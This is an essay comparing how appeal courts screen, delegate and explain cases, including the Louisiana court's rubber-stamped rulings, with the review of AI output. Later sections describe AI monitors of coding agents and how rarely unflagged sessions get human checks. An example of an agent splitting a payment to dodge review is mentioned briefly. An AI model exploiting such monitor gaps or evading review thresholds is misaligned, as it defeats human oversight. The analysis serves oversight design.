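Copus (2020), in *Statistical Precedent*, accepts that courts must ration attention but thinks they do it badly, through "discretion and proxy". Copus proposes that a court train a statistical model on its own past decisions. The model uses features of an appeal, such as its subject, the lower-court judge, the stage at which the case ended and the text of the briefs, to estimate the probability that the court will reverse. The estimate is in effect how frequently the court has reversed similar cases.

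An appeal with a probability near zero or near 100 percent is easy, because the court almost always decides such cases the same way, and Copus expects it to decide them correctly even with little attention. A probability near 50 percent suggests that the law does not settle the matter, so the case deserves more time and perhaps a published opinion. The court could use these estimates to decide which appeals go to staff attorneys, instead of sending them the appeals filed without a lawyer, as it does now. An unrepresented appellant with a strong claim would then have some chance of being noticed.

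Copus, who illustrates the method with a model of the Ninth Circuit's decisions, would also use it after a panel has decided. If the model gave an appeal an 85 percent chance of reversal but the panel affirmed, the court would flag the decision and circulate it to judges outside the panel, who could comment or consider a rehearing by the full court. Flagged decisions that were unpublished would also go on a public "high-risk" list. Short-track cases could then be reconsidered without relying on a busy judge to notice something odd.

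A weakness of the method is that the model learns to predict what the court usually does, which is a good guide to the right answer only if the court is usually right. If unrepresented appellants have been losing good cases on the short track for decades, the model will learn that such cases are easy affirmances. Leaving out the fact that they had no lawyer would not fix this, because the model could often infer it from the style of the brief. Copus lists status quo bias among the concerns about the proposal, along with litigants tailoring their briefs to the model.

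A probability of 50 percent is also ambiguous. It may mean that judges would disagree about the appeal, or that half of the appeals with these features are obvious winners and half are obvious losers, and the model cannot tell them apart. In the second case, a person could often decide the appeal after a quick look, and the court would waste an oral argument on it.

### What a screen catches and what it misses

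By mid-November 2026, the year's count of newly recorded software vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to the technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck reports that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of them, a share that has hardly changed. At that rate, attackers exploit about 1,400 of every 100,000 flaws, and security teams would like to find those first.

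A good screen might flag 95 percent of the flaws attackers will exploit and wrongly flag only 10 percent of the rest. Given 1,400 dangerous flaws and 98,600 harmless ones, it would flag 1,330 of the dangerous ones, miss 70, and flag 9,860 of the harmless ones. The full track would therefore receive 11,190 flaws, about seven in eight of them false alarms. This happens even though the screen is right about most flaws, because there are so many more harmless flaws than dangerous ones.

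Suppose the volume doubles to 200,000 items while the share with dangerous flaws stays at 1.4 percent. The same screen flags 22,380 items, but reviewers still have time for only 11,190. They could read a random half of the flagged items, or make the screen stricter so that it flags only the most suspicious ones. Assume the stricter screen catches 80 percent of the dangerous flaws and wrongly flags 4.5 percent of the other items.

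| Situation | Items read in full | Dangerous flaws among them | Dangerous flaws not read in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 flaws | 11,190 | 1,330 | 70 |
| 200,000 flaws, full track twice as large | 22,380 | 2,660 | 140 |
| 200,000 flaws, same full track, half of the flagged items read | 11,190 | 1,330 | 1,470 |
| 200,000 flaws, same full track, stricter screen | 11,114 | 2,240 | 560 |

The stricter screen is much better than reading half at random, but it still lets through eight times as many dangerous flaws as before. Reviewers on the full track would have trouble noticing the increase. They read about as many items as they used to, and 20 percent of those now matter, up from 12 percent, so to them the screen seems to have improved.

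The Fifth Circuit's rule that three judges must agree before a case is denied oral argument works in the opposite direction. Suppose two screeners check each of the original 100,000 flaws, and an item goes to the short track only if neither flags it. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.25 percent of the dangerous flaws (0.05 × 0.05), so the number of misses falls from 70 to 3 or 4. But between them they will flag 19 percent of the harmless items, and the full track will grow to about 20,130 items. In practice, their mistakes are seldom independent; for example, two screeners who rely on the same misleading summary will tend to miss the same flaws.

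Screening takes time too. Haworth cites a former law clerk's estimate that a clerk could ordinarily screen an appeal in fifteen minutes. At that speed, screening 100,000 flaws would take 25,000 hours, more than the 22,380 hours needed to read the 11,190 flagged ones in full at two hours each. A team in this position will be strongly tempted to let a program do the screening or to use a proxy that takes no time.

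### What to sort AI output by

Someone who screens AI output can sort items by their stakes, meaning what would happen if an item were wrong. A company might send every payment above $10,000 to a person for full review. This works as long as the stakes can be judged from a single item. An AI agent that pays a $10,800 bill in twelve instalments of $900 avoids the review, whether or not the bill was split for that purpose. In software, a one-line change to a component that hundreds of other programs use can do more damage than a thousand new lines in a program nobody depends on.

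Screeners can consider reversibility along with stakes, since a mistake that someone can undo needs less checking beforehand. A deleted file may be recoverable from a backup, while an email full of customer data can't be taken back. But people can undo only the mistakes they notice. An engineer can withdraw a bad change within minutes on the day it goes in, but three months later forty other changes may depend on it. Screeners who send reversible items to the short track are relying on someone to spot errors after the only scheduled review.

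Sorting by novelty resembles the courts' preference for hearing new questions of law. A screener might give a quick look to the tenth routine update of the same kind and a full reading to a change in how a program checks passwords. But AI errors can look ordinary. An invented citation has the same form as a real one. And if a coding tool puts the same faulty lines into three hundred programs, a screener that measures novelty by comparison with earlier work will rate those lines as less novel each time.

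Sorting items by how their producer describes them is also risky when reviewers have nothing to check the description against. Courts rely on such a description when a defence lawyer reports that an appeal has no merit, but the lawyer must also file a brief pointing to anything in the record that might support the appeal, so the judges have something to check. An AI agent that calls a change "minor" provides no such list unless someone requires one, and it may have misunderstood what it did.

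Finally, the screener can use the producer's record and give less attention to a contributor or AI model whose earlier work held up well. A record earned on easy tasks is weak evidence of how the producer will do on hard ones, and a new version of a model may behave differently from the old one under the same name. Newcomers have no record, which puts them in much the same position as appellants without lawyers. The record also depends on how closely anyone checked the work. Fifty changes that reviewers only glanced at will usually leave a clean record whether or not they contained errors, so a screener would learn more from five or ten that someone read in full.

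## Handing the reading to staff or to AI

Besides screening cases to decide how much attention each one gets, appeal courts save time by having staff do much of the reading. A staff attorney reads the whole file and writes up the case, and the judges decide it largely from the write-up. The judges still issue the decision in their own names, so they are responsible for the outcome even though someone else has read the file more closely than they have.

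The Federal Judicial Center studied this arrangement in the mid-1980s, when the appeal courts decided 46 percent of their cases without argument. For *Deciding Cases Without Argument*, Cecil and Stienstra (1987) went through the records of four circuits and interviewed nearly all their active judges, along with each court's clerk and senior staff attorney. The courts differed widely in how much work they delegated to staff attorneys. In the Third Circuit, staff attorneys did little more than assemble the papers for appeals without lawyers. In the Ninth Circuit, they reviewed every case and wrote long memos on those that seemed not to need argument. The Fifth Circuit's method lay in between, and most other circuits had copied it in some form.

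### From staff memo to three votes

In the years Haworth studied, the Fifth Circuit's judges did their own screening. By 1985 staff attorneys took the first look at about half of the cases, including criminal appeals, prisoners' petitions and Social Security claims. Tax and bankruptcy appeals went straight to the judges.

In a prisoner's appeal, once both sides had filed their briefs, a clerk sent the file to the staff attorneys' office. The director or an assistant looked through it and, if oral argument seemed unnecessary, gave it to a staff attorney, who had 45 days to write a memo. The memo set out each side's arguments, the history of the case, the relevant law and the facts, with references to the record (the full file from the lower court). Other staff attorneys checked the memo unless its author was new, in which case a supervisor helped to write it. The director described the memo's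 purpose as "to package the case", and it did not include a draft decision.

The memo and the file then went to the first of three judges on a panel that never met. This judge could send the appeal to the argument calendar, or write a decision and pass everything to the second judge, who passed it to the third. Each judge had 45 days and could insist on argument. If a party had asked for argument, all three also had to agree on the decision.

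Staff attorneys did not draft these decisions, but their words often ended up in them. Three judges told Cecil and Stienstra that they usually had the memo photocopied and edited the copy into the final decision, and a fourth frequently used a memo "verbatim". Several judges told their law clerks to rely on the memo when drafting. But one made the law clerks finish a draft before opening the memo, so that it would not bias them.

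Relying on staff attorneys' writing did help appellants get an explanation. The Fifth Circuit's judges could usually offer one because a staff attorney had already written most of it. The Third Circuit's judges, who delegated almost nothing, gave no reasons in more than half of the cases they decided without argument.

### How closely the judges checked

Cecil and Stienstra recorded what 13 of the Fifth Circuit's judges read when a case first reached them. All 13 read the staff memo if there was one. Eleven routinely read the appellant's brief, nine read the other side's brief, and nine read other papers, usually the district court's decision. Only two usually read the complete record, though several others read excerpts.

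Most of these judges could therefore check the memo against the briefs, but they would probably never see anything in the record that both the briefs and the memo overlooked. The danger is greater for people without lawyers, who are less likely to know which parts of the record matter.

The study did not measure how long the judges spent on each case, but one judge said that if a case needed more than half an hour, the screening judge would usually send it to argument. Staff attorneys each wrote eight to ten memos a month, including those on motions, or one every two working days or a little more. The staff attorney, who had no vote, therefore probably spent far longer on the file than any of the three judges.

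Delegation can be justified when staff read more carefully than the judge would. One judge said of prisoners' petitions that "the staff attorneys give these cases more attention than some judges would". A specialist who reads the record for two days may well notice more than a busy judge who would skim it. The judges were nearly unanimous in praising the memos, and many wanted one in every case.

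The study also found that in the year to June 1984, the judges departed from the staff's advice about oral argument in 112 of 852 cases, or 13 percent. When the staff advised against argument, the judges heard it anyway in 13 percent of the cases with lawyers but only 6 percent of those without. Perhaps the staff were better at spotting hopeless appeals when there was no lawyer, or the judges looked at those cases less closely. The court also did not let prisoners without lawyers argue in person, so hearing argument in one of their cases meant appointing a lawyer first.

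All of these departures concerned whether to hear argument. Nobody counted how often a judge read the file and reached a different result from the one the memo pointed to. That count would be a better test of whether the judges were checking the staff's work.

Agreement among the three judges is also weaker evidence than it seems. Judges told Cecil and Stienstra that they seldom disagreed with a colleague's draft, but eight of them also said they knew their colleagues' views and wrote only what the others would accept. Cecil and Stienstra concluded that cases got as much attention as the individual judges thought necessary, and that the essential safeguard was the power of any one judge to send a case to argument. But a judge will use that power only after reading enough to see that something is wrong.

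### The Louisiana Fifth Circuit

Judges can stop reading and leave the rest of the procedure in place. This reportedly happened at Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, a state court near New Orleans, separate from the federal Fifth Circuit. The court handled petitions from prisoners challenging their convictions after an ordinary appeal had failed. Most Louisiana prisoners have no right to a state-funded lawyer at that stage, so many write their own petitions. State law required three judges to review each one.

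Rubin's *The Wrongful Conviction Scandal That Never Happened*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, traces the practice to a judges' meeting in 1994. Edward Dufresne, who later became chief judge, proposed that panels stop ruling on petitions from prisoners without lawyers unless the petitions were "special or unusual". He would oversee the rest alone. The plan takes up two sentences in the minutes, between a long debate about the computer system and a discussion about renting a copier.

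Jerrold Peterson, the court's staff director, then drew up 15 ready-made rulings of one or two sentences each, and an assistant pasted one into each case. Only a couple granted anything, and that was little more than access to a trial transcript. (Courthouse News refers to a list of 14 reasons for denial.) Three judges' names appeared on every ruling, although according to the Herald-Guide's *Suicide gives second chance to parish inmates*, only Dufresne signed.

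Louisiana courts generally charged $50 for a petition, which the local parish usually paid, but by 1999 this court was charging $300. It collected at least $1.7 million in all. The Marshall Project's *His Appeal in Louisiana Was a Sham Proceeding* (2019) describes this as defrauding local officials, who were paying for judicial review that did not take place.

Peterson died in May 2007 and left a letter that revealed the practice. In it, Peterson told the judges that for probably ten years no judge had reviewed any petition from a prisoner without a lawyer. Peterson had prepared the rulings, and a judge had signed them "without so much as a glance". Based on the court's records, Rubin says the practice lasted 12 years and covered 5,000 or more petitions. In other accounts, it lasted 13 years.

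Besides the letter, the minutes confirm that the judges agreed to have one judge oversee petitions that the law assigned to three, as Law360's *High Court Rebuff Highlights Post-Conviction Quagmire* also reports. Former employees told Rubin that everyone at the courthouse knew about it. But the state commission that investigates judges sealed its findings, and no judge faced discipline. The claim that judges read none of the petitions still rests on Peterson's letter and what former staff remember.

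The judges' workload was too small to explain what happened. In the year before the meeting, this court received 235 petitions from prisoners without lawyers, the fewest of the state's five appeal courts, while the court that covers New Orleans received 1,031. Even 5,000 petitions over 12 years come to eight a week. The court had eight judges in 2007, so with three judges on each petition, each judge would have had three a week to read. The judges had apparently turned to nominal review (approval in a reviewer's name without real examination) to save themselves a modest amount of work.

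### How other courts responded

A few months after Peterson's death, the court returned to panels of three, but it did not tell the prisoners whose petitions it had already rejected. They learned of the practice when a defence lawyer took copies of Peterson's documents to the state penitentiary. Hundreds then asked the Louisiana Supreme Court for a fresh review.

In October 2008 that court sent 299 petitions back to the same appeal court, and another 155 followed later. Judges named on the original rulings could not take part. Justice John Weimer dissented, wanting to send the cases to judges from other appeal courts. According to the Herald-Guide, Justice Catherine Kimball replied that it would not be proper to burden those courts or to spend about $200,000 on retired judges and staff. She also objected to relying on the unproven accusations of someone the appeal court had just dismissed.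 The $200,000 comes to about $670 for each of the 299 petitions and is less than an eighth of what the appeal court had collected in fees.

The new review took three years. The judges found a dozen procedural mistakes among the 454 cases and otherwise upheld the denials. According to Law360, none of the first 299 petitioners won relief. Nearly all the petitions may have been hopeless, as judges tend to presume when petitioners have no lawyer. But the reviewing judges also had a reason to uphold the rulings, because finding an injustice would have exposed their colleagues to discipline and the court to lawsuits.

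In one of the petitions, Nathan Brown complained that his defence lawyer had never insisted on a DNA test. The court rejected it within a week. On the second review, judges decided that the lawyer's choice was trial strategy. Brown was later exonerated, as were at least four others whose claims the court had denied during those years. The second decision may still have been legally correct, since the question was whether the lawyer had done an adequate job, not whether Brown was innocent. Even so, the exonerations suggest that some of the petitions deserved a careful reading.

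Another prisoner, Louie Schexnayder, took the matter to the federal courts. A 1996 law requires federal judges to defer to most state court rulings on prisoners' claims. Schexnayder argued that Louisiana's rulings deserved no deference because no court there had fairly considered the petitions, either the first time or the second.

In December 2019, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *Louie M. Schexnayder, Jr. v. Darrel Vannoy, Warden*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with that result because Schexnayder had not clearly raised the argument in the lower courts. But she added that the second review "raises serious due process concerns" and that she expected lower courts to consider how much deference it deserved. Rubin reports that the 454 prisoners have now used up their appeals and can no longer ask the lower courts to do so.

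### Why the rulings gave nothing away

Anyone who read one of Peterson's rulings would have found little to object to. It named three judges, was about as short as many other denials, and reached the usual result for such petitions.

Totals would not have helped much either. Suppose a staff member prepares 100 denials a year for a judge, and each has a 3 percent chance of being wrong. A judge who reads every file and catches every error will change about three of them, so an outsider would see about 97 denials a year from that judge and 100 from a judge who reads nothing. In about one year in twenty, none of the 100 would be wrong (0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.05), and the careful judge would also issue 100 denials.

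Prisoners did notice that rulings from this court came back within days, while other Louisiana appeal courts usually took months, and that the wording hardly varied from one prisoner to the next. Those who helped others with their petitions saw enough of these rulings to become suspicious, whereas officials who saw only the court's statistics would have had more reason to admire its speed than to question it.

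A record of who had opened each file would have exposed the practice. The signatures could not, because a judge can sign a ruling without reading the petition. The federal Fifth Circuit left a better record, with a written memo and a draft that passed through three judges' offices. But even there, staff attorneys had begun presenting some motions to judges by telephone, which saved time but left no memo to show what the judge had heard. The staff director expected objections to the missing "paper trail" and made the orders somewhat more detailed to compensate.

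### AI as the first reader

Some review institutions now give the staff attorney's part of the work to an AI system. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 main-track submissions. The paper also examines the quality of AI reviews in more detail than anyone has examined staff attorneys' memos.

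Researchers had mostly tested AI reviewers by checking whether they recommended accepting the same papers as human reviewers. That is a poor test because human reviewers often disagree with each other. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of what the other accepted. Kim and colleagues therefore looked at individual criticisms. They took 82 papers whose original reviews and first submitted manuscripts were public, all from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. Three AI systems, based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same manuscripts.

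Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews. They decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged whether it mattered, and if it mattered at least a little, whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a measure combining all three judgments, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two AI systems' scores did not differ reliably from that reviewer's.

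The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human did, but they scored well overall because their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. Most of the incorrect ones occurred because the AI reviewers did not know the customs of a research specialty, lost track of material spread over many files, or exaggerated minor problems.

The comparison is demanding because it sets the AI against the best of up to three human reviewers. But it also favours the AI, which could make at most five criticisms per paper and made 4.2 on average. The human reviews averaged 8.8, including some requests for small corrections that nobody would put among their top five. People limited to five criticisms might have scored higher. Newer models have replaced all three of those tested, so the scores are already slightly out of date.

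A false criticism does less harm if the reader can check it quickly. The AI reviewers had to quote evidence for each point, much as the staff attorneys had to refer to the record. In one review, the AI objected that a method for simulating molecules could fail when two of its inputs became too similar. It quoted the line of code responsible and a warning from the software's documentation, and reported that a small test had produced the failure. An editor with some programming knowledge could confirm this in minutes. It would take much longer to check that the AI had not missed other problems in the code.

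### Several AI reviewers are not several independent checks

An editor who adds more AI reviewers to catch what the first one overlooked may gain less than by adding human reviewers. Kim and colleagues found that the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for two human reviewers.

Suppose a batch of papers contains 1,000 serious errors and each of three AI reviewers catches 700 of them. If their misses are independent, all three will miss an error only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so 27 errors will get through.

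Now suppose that none of the three can recognise 200 of the errors, and that each catches 87.5 percent of the other 800. Each still catches 700, so each would score the same as before if tested alone. Together they will miss all 200 of those errors and one or two of the others (800 × 0.125³ ≈ 1.6), so about 202 errors will get through instead of 27. A fourth AI reviewer with the same weakness could catch at most the last one or two. A person who catches only half of all errors, but whose misses are unrelated to the AI's, would catch about 100 of the 202.

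The 21 percent figure counts what both AI reviewers noticed, so it does not prove that real AI reviewers share blind spots to this extent. Two excellent reviewers would also overlap a great deal, because both would find the real problems. Measuring shared blind spots directly would require giving the reviewers papers with known errors and counting how many errors all of them miss. Still, the study found 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers did not share, which makes common blind spots likely.

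The same study gives a good reason to add one AI reviewer to a human panel. About a quarter of the AI's criticisms were unlike any the human reviewers raised. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can complement people but should not replace them. If an editor replaces two of three human reviewers with AI systems, the paper still gets three reviews, but probably from a narrower range of viewpoints.

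### AI that watches other AI

Companies also use AI to read the work of AI agents, which produce far too much for people to follow. In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that reads the sessions of its internal coding agents after they end. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), an AI model examines what an agent did and the reasoning it produced, then sends suspicious cases to people.

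*OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that this system read tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts that needed human review, many of them from deliberate tests. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team could examine carefully. If the system read at least 20 million sessions, the alerts led people to no more than one session in 20,000.

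OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a version with more layers. The first uses activation probes, which are simple detectors that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer comes next, then an AI agent that investigates, then a further automated investigation. People respond at the end. Layers like these let a company run a check that takes little compute on a huge number of sessions and save the more intensive checks for the few that look suspicious.

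An AI monitor replaces more human reading than the federal Fifth Circuit's staff attorneys did. Every case there reached a judge along with its file, so the judge could read more than the memo. People who rely on an AI monitor normally see only what it flags, so nearly all sessions are read only by the AI. This is similar to Dufresne's plan to show panels only the "special or unusual" petitions. But OpenAI describes its system publicly and does not put a person's name on sessions that nobody opened, so others can ask how well the monitor reads.

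People can check a sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag, but they are unlikely to find what it missed when serious cases are rare. Suppose 20 million sessions include 20 serious ones, and the monitor misses two. A team that reads 1,000 unflagged sessions chosen at random has about one chance in 10,000 of finding either. OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, where the company knows what they should flag.

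## Deciding without giving reasons

A judge who has read an appeal carefully can still save time by not explaining the result, because opinions are slow to write. *Bottom-Rung Appeals* (McAlister, 2023) mentions a judge, an extreme case, whose opinions sometimes went through thirty or more drafts. If a judge needs two hours to read an appeal and six to write a full opinion, then in a forty-hour week the judge can decide five appeals with opinions or twenty with the single word "affirmed", reading each one equally closely.

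That single word is the shortest kind of summary disposition. Most unpublished decisions are longer, and some run to several pages. Brown, Ford and colleagues (2022), in *Is Unpublished Unequal?*, point out that the label "unpublished" combines four separate matters: whether a decision binds later panels, whether it gives reasons, whether lawyers may cite it, and whether the public can obtain it. Lawyers may cite any unpublished decision issued by a federal court since the start of 2007. How much these decisions explain and how easy they are to find depend largely on the court.

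In fiscal year 2021, 86.3 percent of the regional appeals courts' merits decisions were unpublished. The share was 81.6 percent in 2005, when the courts received about 50 percent more appeals than in 2021. Decisions with no explanation are much rarer. By the courts' own count, they made up about 8 percent of merits decisions in fiscal year 2017, although the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, gave no reasons in more than half of its cases.

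### What reasons are for

Writing out the reasons for a decision can expose a mistake. A judge who has to explain why each of an appellant's arguments fails must find the fact or rule that defeats it, and may discover that there isn't one. If the judge only has to vote, it's possible to overlook an argument. But when a staff attorney drafts the decision, the attorney gets most of this benefit, and the judge gets it only by comparing the draft with the briefs. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors judges catch this way.

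The losing side also needs the reasons, and these can be brief. McAlister reprints two Fourth Circuit rulings from 2017 that show the difference brief reasons make. In one, Althea Hughes had appealed the dismissal of a suit against Bank of America. The court wrote that it had reviewed the record, found "no reversible error" and affirmed for the district court's reasons. Hughes could look those reasons up, but had presumably appealed because they seemed wrong, and the ruling mentions none of the arguments from the appeal.

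In the other case, Chandra Padgett challenged a sentencing decision. The court explained that it had no power to review decisions the law leaves to the sentencing judge's discretion, and that Padgett had raised nothing else. This ruling has only about one more sentence of text than the first, but Padgett could check it by looking up the statute or rereading the brief for a point the court had missed. The Fourth Circuit reports that all its decisions give reasons, so the official statistics count both as reasoned.

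In *Downright Indifference* (2020), McAlister argues that perfunctory rulings can weaken a court's legitimacy by making people doubt that it took them seriously. Someone who never appeared before the judges has only the written decision to go by. A statement that the court reviewed the record offers little reassurance, because the court could include it whether or not a judge had read the file.

Reasons also help people outside the case. The next litigant can use them to decide whether an argument is worth making. Outsiders can use them to criticise the court, as Azad notes in a review of *Downright Indifference*. A scholar who reads that an appeal failed because the appellant missed a deadline can look up the date. If the court writes only "affirmed", the scholar would have to read the briefs and the record and decide the appeal again.

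### How much explanation people get

*Bottom-Rung Appeals* covers 11,065 merits decisions that the twelve regional courts issued in the first half of 2017. McAlister's research assistants recorded each decision's length and other features, and McAlister matched these records to the judiciary's database, which shows how each case ended and whether the appellant had a lawyer. Published decisions averaged 4,607 words and unpublished ones 962.

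To compare similar cases, McAlister looked at appeals that the court had affirmed without oral argument in an unpublished decision. These decisions averaged 1,084 words for appellants with lawyers and 666 for those without. McAlister describes the decisions for unrepresented appellants as about half as long, though by these averages they were 61 percent as long. The gap widens if the represented group excludes criminal appeals.

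Part of the gap arises because the two groups have different mixes of courts. The Eleventh Circuit, where decisions tend to be long, supplied 479 of the 2,561 decisions in cases with lawyers but only 162 of the 2,175 in cases without. If the cases without lawyers had the same mix of courts as those with lawyers, their decisions would average about 780 words, which is still only 72 percent of the average for cases with lawyers.

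| Circuit | Average words, appellant with a lawyer | Average words, appellant without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 621 | 178 |
| Eighth | 818 | 218 |
| Ninth | 444 | 346 |
| Fifth | 617 | 552 |
| Third | 1,931 | 1,170 |
| Tenth | 2,186 | 1,366 |
| Eleventh | 1,600 | 1,450 |

The widest gap is between represented appellants in the Tenth Circuit and unrepresented appellants in the Fourth, with decisions about twelve times as long in the Tenth. Most of that difference comes from the court. An unrepresented appellant in the Tenth Circuit gets more than twice as many words as a represented one in the Fourth. In the Fifth and Ninth Circuits, the median decision is no shorter for people without lawyers, so the difference in averages there must come from a minority of long decisions.

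The difficulty of the cases does not easily explain the differences between courts. McAlister doubts that the Fourth Circuit receives far weaker appeals than the neighbouring Third, which writes more than six times as much for unrepresented appellants. How courts divide the work may explain more. The Tenth Circuit has the fewest filings per judge, and its judges do all the screening themselves. In the Third, staff attorneys handle unrepresented appeals by default, but judges' own offices write the decisions in cases that reach the argument calendar, even if the judges later cancel the argument.

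### Decisions that nobody can find

Outsiders cannot use even a well-reasoned decision if they cannot find it. Commercial legal databases were missing many federal appeal decisions, although lawyers and scholars had long assumed that they held nearly all of them, as did the companies that run them. *Invisible Adjudication* (Kagan, Gill and Marouf, 2018) found that large numbers of immigration rulings were missing, and *Missing Decisions* (McAlister, 2021) showed that the problem was much wider. The courts reported 34,045 merits decisions in fiscal year 2017, but searches of the three main databases returned fewer than 25,000 results each, leaving at least 27 percent unaccounted for.

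Rantanen's *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit* pointed out that this estimate relied on summary tables. *Bottom-Rung Appeals* compared individual cases and found a larger shortfall. The Bloomberg Law database lacked 7,117 of the 18,182 merits decisions from the six months, or 39 percent. More than 500 of the missing decisions were linked appeals that the Third Circuit had settled in a single opinion. After removing these and some similar cases, McAlister counted 6,349 missing unpublished decisions.

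The courts had classed 4,887 of these as reasoned, though McAlister's introduction gives the figure as more than 5,000. About 85 percent of the 6,349 involved prisoners, criminal defendants or immigrants. Roughly a third were requests by prisoners for permission to challenge a conviction again, which are narrower than ordinary appeals. But the missing decisions also included 246 appeals that ended in at least a partial reversal or a remand, which sends the case back for another look.

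Decisions go missing from the databases because of how courts label them. The First Circuit, in New England, posts decisions it labels "opinions" on its free website, and the databases copy them from there. It files many other decisions as "judgments" in the federal docket system, which charges ten cents a page and has no keyword search. *Missing Decisions* examined 253 of these judgments. Half had 140 words or fewer, but most cited earlier cases and applied the law to the facts.

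In one of them, *Jones v. Gelb*, a prisoner said an officer had repeatedly pepper-sprayed him while he sat on the ground in arm and leg restraints. The First Circuit ruled in 2017 that a jury could find the officer had acted maliciously. It relied on decisions from other circuits, which suggests it had few of its own on the point. A prisoner with a similar complaint could not have found the ruling by searching a database for "pepper spray". Government lawyers are more likely to know about such rulings because they took part in the earlier cases.

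Coverage may have improved since. For fiscal year 2018, two of the three databases returned more results than there were merits decisions, although those results included duplicates and procedural orders.

### Whether shorter decisions are worse decisions

None of these figures measures how many results were wrong. McAlister's comparison of lengths covers only appeals that the courts affirmed, and length can't show which of those decisions, if any, were mistaken.

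Length is also an imperfect measure of reasoning, as the Hughes and Padgett rulings show. McAlister's assistants tried to judge directly whether each decision gave reasons of its own, but when a second person checked 396 entries, they disagreed with the first on about one in eight. McAlister therefore relied mainly on word counts. Courts with longer decisions tended to have fewer decisions that lacked independent reasons (a correlation of −0.53), but with only twelve courts, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about one time in thirteen.

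The gap in length may also have innocent explanations. A lawyer may raise five distinct issues where an unrepresented person raises one, which gives the court more to answer. Lawyers also talk some clients out of hopeless appeals. McAlister acknowledges that the study assumes the two groups' cases are equally complex.

People without lawyers asked for a rehearing in 20.5 percent of cases, close to the overall rate of 19.2 percent, which McAlister cites as evidence that they are not unusually litigious. A fairer comparison seems to be with people who had lawyers and whose appeals ended without argument or a published decision, and they asked in only 11.7 percent of cases. The higher rate among people without lawyers does not show that their appeals were weak, since someone who receives a three-sentence decision may well suspect that the court overlooked something.

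The evidence on publication raises the same difficulty. Brown and colleagues examined more than 400,000 appeals and found that only 2.1 percent of those brought by people without lawyers from 2008 to 2018 led to a published opinion. Appellants with lawyers were over twelve times as likely to get one. Courts published 6.3 percent of decisions in appeals from the immigration board and 59 percent in environmental cases.

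Courts are supposed to publish decisions that add something to the law, and environmental cases may raise more new questions. Brown and colleagues say their figures do not show that lacking a lawyer causes a decision to go unpublished. But *Opinion Authorship and Precedential Status* (Varsava, 2024) found that, with other factors held constant, courts were more likely to publish opinions by men than by women, and by white judges than by Black judges. If that finding is right, novelty cannot be the whole explanation.

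These studies show that people without lawyers get less explanation on average and far fewer precedents, and that decisions about prisoners and immigrants are especially hard to find. This does not prove that courts decide more of these cases wrongly, since a court could write only three sentences in every easy case and still decide each one correctly.

Wrong results are harder to count when a court doesn't give reasons. Suppose two courts each wrongly affirm 20 of 1,000 appeals, and outsiders spot ten of the errors at the court that explains its decisions but only one at the court that doesn't. Anyone who judged the courts by their known errors would think the court that gives reasons was ten times worse.

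Statistical research has a similar limitation. In *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, Howell (2026) used more than 700,000 published opinions from 24 state appeal courts to test whether adding judges changed how often the courts reversed decisions. The study found no clear effect, but published opinions cannot show what happened in the unpublished cases, where extra time might matter most.

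Giving few reasons may also make a group of cases look weaker than it is. McAlister argues that when courts say little about prisoners' claims, the law on those claims develops slowly, so the next prisoner has less to rely on and is more likely to lose. McAlister concedes that more reasoning could also create more law against prisoners, but thinks the benefits outweigh this risk and wants Congress to require courts to give at least minimal reasons in all but frivolous appeals.

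### What an approval log should contain

People who review AI output often leave even less behind than an appeal court does. Suppose an AI agent changes how a website resets forgotten passwords. It edits two files and installs a new version of a software library that another group maintains. The reviewer approves the change, and the log says: "Change 4127, approved, R. Osei, 3 March." A fuller entry would add three lines:

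- **Examined:** both edited files, and a test in which an expired reset link failed to work.
- **Not examined:** the code of the new library version.
- **Why it passed:** reset links expire after thirty minutes and work only once. The library's maintainers describe their update as minor.

In June, the company discovers that attackers have been getting into accounts by reusing reset links. Its investigators have several questions.

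| Question | Log with only "approved" | Fuller log |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change, and when? | Osei, on 3 March | Osei, on 3 March |
| Did the reviewer read the library's code? | Unknown | No |
| Did the reviewer test whether a link works twice? | Unknown | The entry mentions only a test of an expired link |
| Which other approvals relied on a maintainer's description? | Unknown without reviewing every change again | A search of the log will list those that say so |
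| Did the reviewer really do what the entry describes? | The entry describes nothing | Investigators can compare it with records of opened files and test runs |
| Does the fault lie in the library or the edited files? | Someone has to inspect the code | Someone has to inspect the code |

The fuller entry did not prevent the mistake. Osei claimed that links work only once but had tested only whether they expire. A careful person might have noticed this mismatch while filling in the entry and avoided the mistake. After the attack, investigators can use the same mismatch to decide where to start.

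If each such entry took two minutes to write, the ten reviewers in the earlier example, who handle 240 items a day, would spend 480 minutes a day writing them, or 13 percent of their time. The burden would fall mostly on the short track, where two minutes is a sixth of the 12 minutes each item gets. A team without enough time for this could write full entries for everything on the full track and for a random sample of short-track items.

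The reviewers could also have an AI system write the entries, but a fluent paragraph of reasons would then be no evidence that a person had examined anything. Staff at the Louisiana court had ready-made rulings to paste into each case, and an AI system could write a differently worded ruling for each one. An entry is more useful if it makes a claim someone can check, such as that the reviewer ran a particular test on 3 March. If the testing system has no record of that test, the company knows it cannot rely on the approval.

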